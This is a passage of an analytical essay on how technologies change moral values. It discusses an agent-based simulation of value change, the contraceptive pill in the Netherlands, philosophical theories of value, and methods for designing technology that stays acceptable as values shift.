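Van de Poel and colleagues also compare their results with a survey by Lampert and colleagues in 24 countries. The direction of change matched for only two of the eleven values between the years before the pandemic and its start, and for six during the pandemic. Van de Poel and colleagues describe the trends during the pandemic as similar, but six matches out of eleven is about what one would expect by chance.

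### A simulated society

In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) built an agent-based model to explore what would follow if the theory were true. In this kind of simulation, agents follow simple rules and the researcher observes what happens to the society as a whole.

The agents use technologies to meet needs such as energy. They prefer technologies that fit their society's values and that they have often used. Using a technology can worsen a moral problem, whose severity runs from zero to ten. Agents can notice the problem fairly early if their society has a value that helps detect it. Otherwise they notice it only once it is severe.

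Societies in the model can then respond in three ways. They can raise the importance of the relevant value for a while, which represents dynamism, raise it permanently, which represents adaptation, or try to invent a technology that fits their values. If the problems a value addresses do not occur for some time, the society forgets the value.

De Wildt and van de Poel illustrate the rules with a society that values safety and reliability and therefore prefers coal to nuclear power. The society overlooks the environmental damage from coal until it is severe, and then comes to value sustainability. That may lead it to develop wind power, which causes new problems, such as noise.

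They ran the model 7,168 times with different settings for six parameters, including a society's openness to change and the size of changes in its needs. They wanted to see whether it could reproduce four phenomena: the stability of values, differences in societies' openness to change, moral revolutions, and *lock-in*, which here means that people continue to use a morally unacceptable technology. They tested seven hypotheses about these phenomena and report support for six.

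One hypothesis was that societies need stable values to deal with moral problems. A parameter called "value memory", which ranges from 0 to 100, determines how quickly a society forgets values it is not using. When value memory was below about 20, agents discovered most problems only once they had become severe. Above 20, agents often discovered problems through existing values, and the total severity of problems was lower.

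Two hypotheses concerned openness. Societies that resisted change coped worse with sudden changes in their needs, such as those a drought might cause. Open societies had fewer known moral problems but more unnoticed ones, and they created more new problems. De Wildt and van de Poel suggest that this is because new technologies bring new problems.

In the model, moral revolutions are large changes in the importance of values within a short time. Three hypotheses linked them to numerous or severe moral problems, to external shocks, and to societies having few values. Before a revolution, the simulated societies faced an average of 7,242 moral problems, compared with 5,549 in general, and often had only two values. The difference of about 30% probably means more than the totals, since the paper's picture of the model shows only five moral problems. Revolutions were also more frequent when shocks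 were stronger.

The runs did not confirm the last hypothesis, that value change combined with little innovation causes lock-in. Societies had many short lock-ins when there was little innovation and most value changes were temporary. When there was plenty of innovation, they had only a few short lock-ins if most changes were temporary, but several longer ones if most were permanent, perhaps because suitable inventions took time to arrive. The model cannot produce the classic form of lock-in, in which people keep using a technology although a better one is available, because its agents always choose an acceptable technology when they can.

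The program's rules make several of the results likely, so it is less impressive that six hypotheses held. The program raises the importance of values when moral problems become severe, so it is not surprising that large rises tend to occur when there are many problems. Values also help agents notice problems early, so a society that keeps forgetting its values will usually notice problems late. De Wildt and van de Poel say that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the pragmatist theory or from other modelling choices.

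Innovation, one of those choices, is not among van de Poel and Kudina's three processes, and it allows a society to solve a moral problem without changing its values. De Wildt and van de Poel also added the stability of values to their list of phenomena only after they saw that values could disappear in the model, which seemed undesirable to them. The stability result is therefore a check on a known difficulty and gives the theory less support than a successful prediction would. They did not compare their results with real-world data, so the simulation can show that the theory's assumptions are workable but not that actual societies behave this way.

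The model also leaves out much of what the theory is about. It treats emergence as an extreme case of adaptation, in which a value's importance rises from zero. The program creates a suitable value when agents respond to a problem, whereas people have to work out what the value is. Each value in the model has a level of importance and a set of problems it helps to detect, but no meaning that anyone could reinterpret, so the model could not represent the dispute over what privacy meant for Google Glass.

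## When is a change in values justified, and how should designers respond?

In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) separates descriptive accounts, which explain why a change in values happened, from normative accounts, which judge it, because even a complete history of how a society's values changed would not settle whether they had changed for the better. His main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Someone who accepts his explanation of how the pill changed Dutch sexual morality can still welcome the change, regret it or think it morally neutral.

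### The pill in the Netherlands

Van de Poel takes three principles for explaining value change from the French sociologist Raymond Boudon. *Methodological singularism* means explaining particular changes, such as the one in Dutch sexual morality, instead of looking for general laws. *Methodological individualism* means tracing each change to the actions of individuals, because laws, institutions and technologies can influence what people do but cannot act themselves. The third principle, which goes back to Max Weber, is to interpret people's actions as meaningful responses to their situation as they see it. These responses need not be calculated, since Weber also recognised actions driven by habit or emotion.

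When the pill arrived in the Netherlands around 1963, a conservative sexual morality was still dominant, although people's private values had already begun to shift. Van de Poel's paper also discusses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's idea of *pluralistic ignorance*, which shows how both can be true. People may all follow a norm they privately reject, because each believes the others approve of it. In Sudan and Burkina Faso, for instance, female genital cutting is widespread although surveys find little support for it.

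The pill made casual sex less risky, which let more people act on their private views. Van de Poel doubts that this was enough, since condoms had existed for centuries. The pill's reliability also mattered. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives that often failed, because they did not want to add to the number of abortions, and the pill addressed that worry. Women also took it separately from sex, sometimes for purely medical reasons, which made it less taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, though probably not all of them did so because they wanted looser morals.

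But the abortion rate hardly changed. As people came to see having children as something they could plan, they became less willing to accept accidental pregnancies, which may have cancelled out the effect of better contraception. This illustrates why Boudon's approach starts with individuals, whose choices can add up to a result that none of them intended.

Van de Poel only outlines an explanation, and much of it depends on the private shift that came before the pill. To explain that shift, he relies on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's claim that generations in affluent societies care less about material security and more about freedom. This claim is very general, given that Van de Poel wants to explain particular changes one at a time.

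Still, there is good reason to keep to particular cases. Nickel points out that the pill meant something different to many Black Americans, who had only recently regained control over having children after slavery. For them, it came alongside forced sterilization, and such technologies helped to stigmatize Black fertility.

Methodological individualism is more controversial. Nickel discusses the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes while growing up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and cannot remember when he lost them. Pleasants concludes that social structure explains such changes better than individual experience does. Nickel replies that the experiences may have been too ordinary to remember. An ethnographer in Jordan, for example, observed women adjusting to new ideas about marriage in everyday conversations. Boudon's approach can allow for such changes,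 because it lets social structures shape what individuals do. But if people gradually adopt new values without noticing, it is harder to interpret the change as their response to anything.

### Did moral values themselves change?

Under a normative account, a change may count as progress, regress or morally neutral. The question may also remain open, for instance because a technology is so new that nobody has the experience needed to judge it. Such an account does not require moral values themselves to change, since one can measure changing opinions against a fixed standard.

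Whether the standard itself can change is a separate question, and van de Poel doubts that it did in the case of the pill. Dutch people's views about sex outside marriage changed, and their desires probably did too. It doesn't follow that such sex used to be wrong and then became acceptable, and he sees no obvious factor that would have made it acceptable.

This seems a little hasty. The pill greatly reduced the risk of an unwanted child, so anyone who had thought casual sex wrong because of that risk now had a reason to think it less wrong. The doctors reasoned similarly about prescriptions. Van de Poel could answer that their values stayed the same and only the actions those values supported changed. That is a good answer, but he would have to separate values from judgments about conduct more carefully than he does when he discusses "sexual morality" as a single thing.

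### Desires, facts and beliefs

Van de Poel compares two kinds of theory to find out whether moral values can change. *Desire-based* theories reduce values to desires, which makes it easy to explain how people know their values and why values motivate them. *Realist* theories hold that values exist independently of what anybody thinks. This fits the way many people regard their values as true and not just as opinions, but makes it harder to explain how anyone finds out about values.

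His first test of a theory of value is whether it allows values to change. Desires change, so desire-based theories pass easily. More sophisticated versions count only refined desires, such as those a person would have if fully informed, so change is rarer but still possible. Realists have more trouble, because many of them think values are universal properties that cannot change.

Van de Poel also asks how well each theory fits with social science, and finds that none is clearly best. Desire-based theories seem to fit better because social scientists usually treat values as something in people's minds. But many psychologists describe values as beliefs, and the people they study often consider their values objective. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people would probably give up their values if they saw them as mere preferences or as serving some social function. Van de Poel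 leaves open whether this is true, but it would be awkward for a theory that treats values as tools.

The last test is whether the theory provides a standard that is not merely relative to each person or group. Realism provides one, at least if people can find out what it is. To pass, desire-based theories have to show that some desires deserve more authority than others. Second-order desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes, are one candidate, but they can be unethical too.

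The philosopher Graham Oddie considers another possibility, that people who care about each other revise their desires in light of what the others want. Suppose Anna wants the heating at 16 degrees and Ben wants it at 22. If each moves to the midpoint, they agree on 19. But if Ben cares only about himself, he stays at 22 while Anna moves to 19, then to 20.5, and keeps getting closer to 22. The egoist gets his way in this simplified example, as he does in Oddie's own analysis. Van de Poel concludes that no theory that reduces values entirely to desires will be satisfying.

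He suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A *justified* change in values would then be a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, for example after people gain new information or experiences. Van Der Weij and colleagues give examples of both. Designers may learn that a technology damages health. People felt uncomfortable at dinner with somebody wearing Google Glass, even when it was not recording, and this experience suggested that privacy was about shared space as well as information.

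This proposal is attractive because it allows that people can learn about values even when what is valuable hasn't changed. But it needs an account of what counts as evidence for a moral belief. Discomfort at dinner may reveal something about privacy, but many people have also felt discomfort at seeing a mixed-race couple, and that revealed only their prejudice. Van de Poel thinks it is reasonable to assume that moral knowledge becomes more reliable with experience. That may be true in general, but experience can also entrench a prejudice.

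### How well does this fit the pragmatist theory?

In their 2022 paper, van de Poel and Kudina describe values as devices and say that new situations drive value change more than changes in moral beliefs do. The difference between this view and one that treats values as beliefs is partly one of emphasis, because a value can be both. A sea chart is a tool for sailors and also a set of claims about where the rocks are. In the same way, privacy can be both a device for judging phones and a belief about what is good. A new situation can also cause a belief to change.

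The remaining disagreement is about success, since a belief should be true or at least well supported, while a tool should work. If villagers believe that a river spirit punishes polluters, their belief may keep the river clean for centuries without being justified. Dewey would have resisted such a sharp contrast between truth and what works, but van de Poel leaves room for something to be valuable "in a more objective, moral sense".

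Van de Poel (2024) writes in *Design for values* that values seem to denote what people have reason to value, whether or not they do value it, and that discrimination is not morally valuable just because some people find it important. Yet a widely shared habit of judging people by race would seem to meet van de Poel and Kudina's definition of a value. He needs both a descriptive and a normative notion of value, and different words for them would help.

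Two of van de Poel's papers are also in tension over what causes value change. Following Boudon, he denies that any prime mover, such as class struggle or technological development, determines it in every case. Yet he and Kudina describe new indeterminate situations as its primary driver. The papers are compatible if inquiry into such situations is one of several mechanisms that researchers have to look for in each case. The example of the pill supports this weaker reading, since van de Poel attributes that change mainly to the pill making existing wishes easier to act on and removing the doctors' objection. The earlier private shift may have begun with unease, but he gives no evidence that it did.

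### Is resolving a situation a kind of progress?

Van de Poel and Kudina end their paper with the hope that continuous inquiry can gradually improve the human condition. This suggests that a change in values counts as progress if it helps to resolve a situation that the old values could not. But people use values to judge whether a situation is resolved, and those values may have changed as well.

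This problem is manageable within one inquiry. With the contact-tracing app, for example, redefining privacy would not stop employers from asking to see workers' phones. The problem is worse over many inquiries. A town that installs cameras in its main square may first revise its idea of privacy and later its ideas about safety and public life. Each change may look like an improvement to the people who make it, even if the original residents would have hated the result. The standard can therefore support the claim that people have solved a particular problem, but not that their values are better overall than those of a century ago.

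A relativist could also object that unease can end in many ways. People get used to injustice, entertainment distracts them, or the police silence anyone who complains. The Deweyan reply is that inquiry has to transform the situation, not just people's feelings about it. This reply is a good answer to the case of distraction, because villagers who stop thinking about a poisoned well will still get ill.

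Suppression is harder to rule out, because it does transform the situation. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), Bertrand Russell similarly objected that Dewey's definition of inquiry also covers a drill sergeant turning a crowd of recruits into an orderly unit. A pragmatist can rightly reply that the silenced people are part of the situation and that their trouble continues. But this reply assumes that everybody's trouble counts, which a society that silences people may well deny. Somebody who asked only the pill's satisfied users, and no women who had been sterilized against their will, might think the pill had resolved matters.

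The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a standard closer to this concern. As Nickel summarises it, moral progress occurs when a set of values becomes more acceptable to dissidents in an ideal conversation, so silencing them would not qualify. But somebody has to decide what makes a conversation ideal, and van de Poel objects to desire-based theories partly because the choice of "ideal" conditions already depends on values. Nickel avoids the issue because his criticism of other accounts concerns how values change in society, and he does not mean to imply that moral values themselves change.

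Van de Poel's idea of justified belief is probably more useful here than anything in the pragmatist paper. Silencing complaints gives nobody a new reason to think an arrangement is good, and it destroys evidence that the arrangement is bad. Pragmatists can use this to distinguish learning from the mere absence of complaints, though it does not refute a thoroughgoing relativist, who will ask why those reasons should count.

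### Designing for values that may change

Designers have to consider both changes in what people value, which affect whether they will accept a technology, and changes in what people have good reason to value, which affect whether they should accept it. In 2018, Van de Poel proposed technical features for dealing with value change, and Van Der Weij and colleagues combine such features with anticipation, experiments and monitoring.

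To anticipate changes, they suggest writing scenarios that describe current morality, the controversies a technology might cause and how those controversies might end. De Wildt and Schweizer explore a more formal method called cross-impact balances, which they have applied to voice assistants and to gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Researchers using the method rate how far each possible development would promote or hinder the others, then look for consistent combinations.

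No one can prepare for every imaginable future. Jeroen Hopster, in *Future value change* (2022), proposes that researchers consider only *realistic possibilities*, for which they have some positive evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. There is no reason to expect a world in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees, even though one can imagine it. Changes in the moral significance of a practice, however, have many precedents. In England, for example, birth outside marriage was a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century and is hardly one now.

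Hopster also recommends looking first for changes that would make a design harmful, then asking whether they are realistic. He borrows this approach from climate policy, where an unlikely event such as the collapse of an Atlantic current may deserve attention because it would do so much damage. This seems sensible when nobody can estimate probabilities well, but designers will usually judge what counts as harm by today's values.

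Since designers won't anticipate everything, Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying a new technology on a small scale before introducing it widely, for example by testing prototypes with questionnaires and focus groups. They also want designers to keep monitoring and redesigning a product throughout its life. Van de Poel gives the example of an energy-saving product that is so cheap to run that people use it more, which cancels out the savings. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a diagramming tool for such long-term tracking. The tool centres on an event during which something changes, and it follows values and the other main parts of a project from the first design to maintenance. The chapter combines the diagrams with historical methods for identifying what caused the change.

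Monitoring can detect that people care less about privacy, but it cannot show that a company would be right to remove privacy protections. Van de Poel therefore argues that designers should not accept without question the values of stakeholders (the people a technology affects). He recommends deliberating with them about which values there are good reasons to pursue, and warns that simple negotiation may favour the powerful.

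Designers can also prepare the technology itself for changes in values. An *adaptable* design lets people change the product, as with a modular building or an app with customizable settings. A design that is *flexible in use* lets people use the same product in different ways, as with a thermostat that they can also control by hand. A *value-robust* design remains good enough without adjustment even if people come to rank or understand its values differently.

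Suppose a city is choosing between three sensor-controlled street lighting systems. It scores each from 0 to 10 on performance, privacy and sustainability. Today's residents weight these values at 80%, 10% and 10%. The city also considers a future in which privacy gets 60%, performance 30% and sustainability 10%, and another in which sustainability gets 60%, performance 30% and privacy 10%.

| System | Performance | Privacy | Sustainability | Today's values | Privacy first | Sustainability first | Average |
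|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

System A is best for today's values but has the lowest average. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend the design with the best average, which is C. They also describe a value-robust design as one that is still "good enough" when values change, and if that means scoring at least 6, only B qualifies. The two criteria can therefore conflict, and a city that wants to avoid a serious failure should probably prefer B.

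A plain average also treats the three futures as equally likely. A has the highest expected score if the city puts the chance of today's values lasting above about 83% and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two futures. The calculation can't include a value that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to combine robustness with adaptability.

These precautions cost money and sometimes reduce performance. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* acknowledges that designers cannot use every method in every project. Adaptability also carries a moral risk. A city that can update its street lights to collect less data can usually also update them to collect more, so it has to decide who may make such changes and what reasons they must give.
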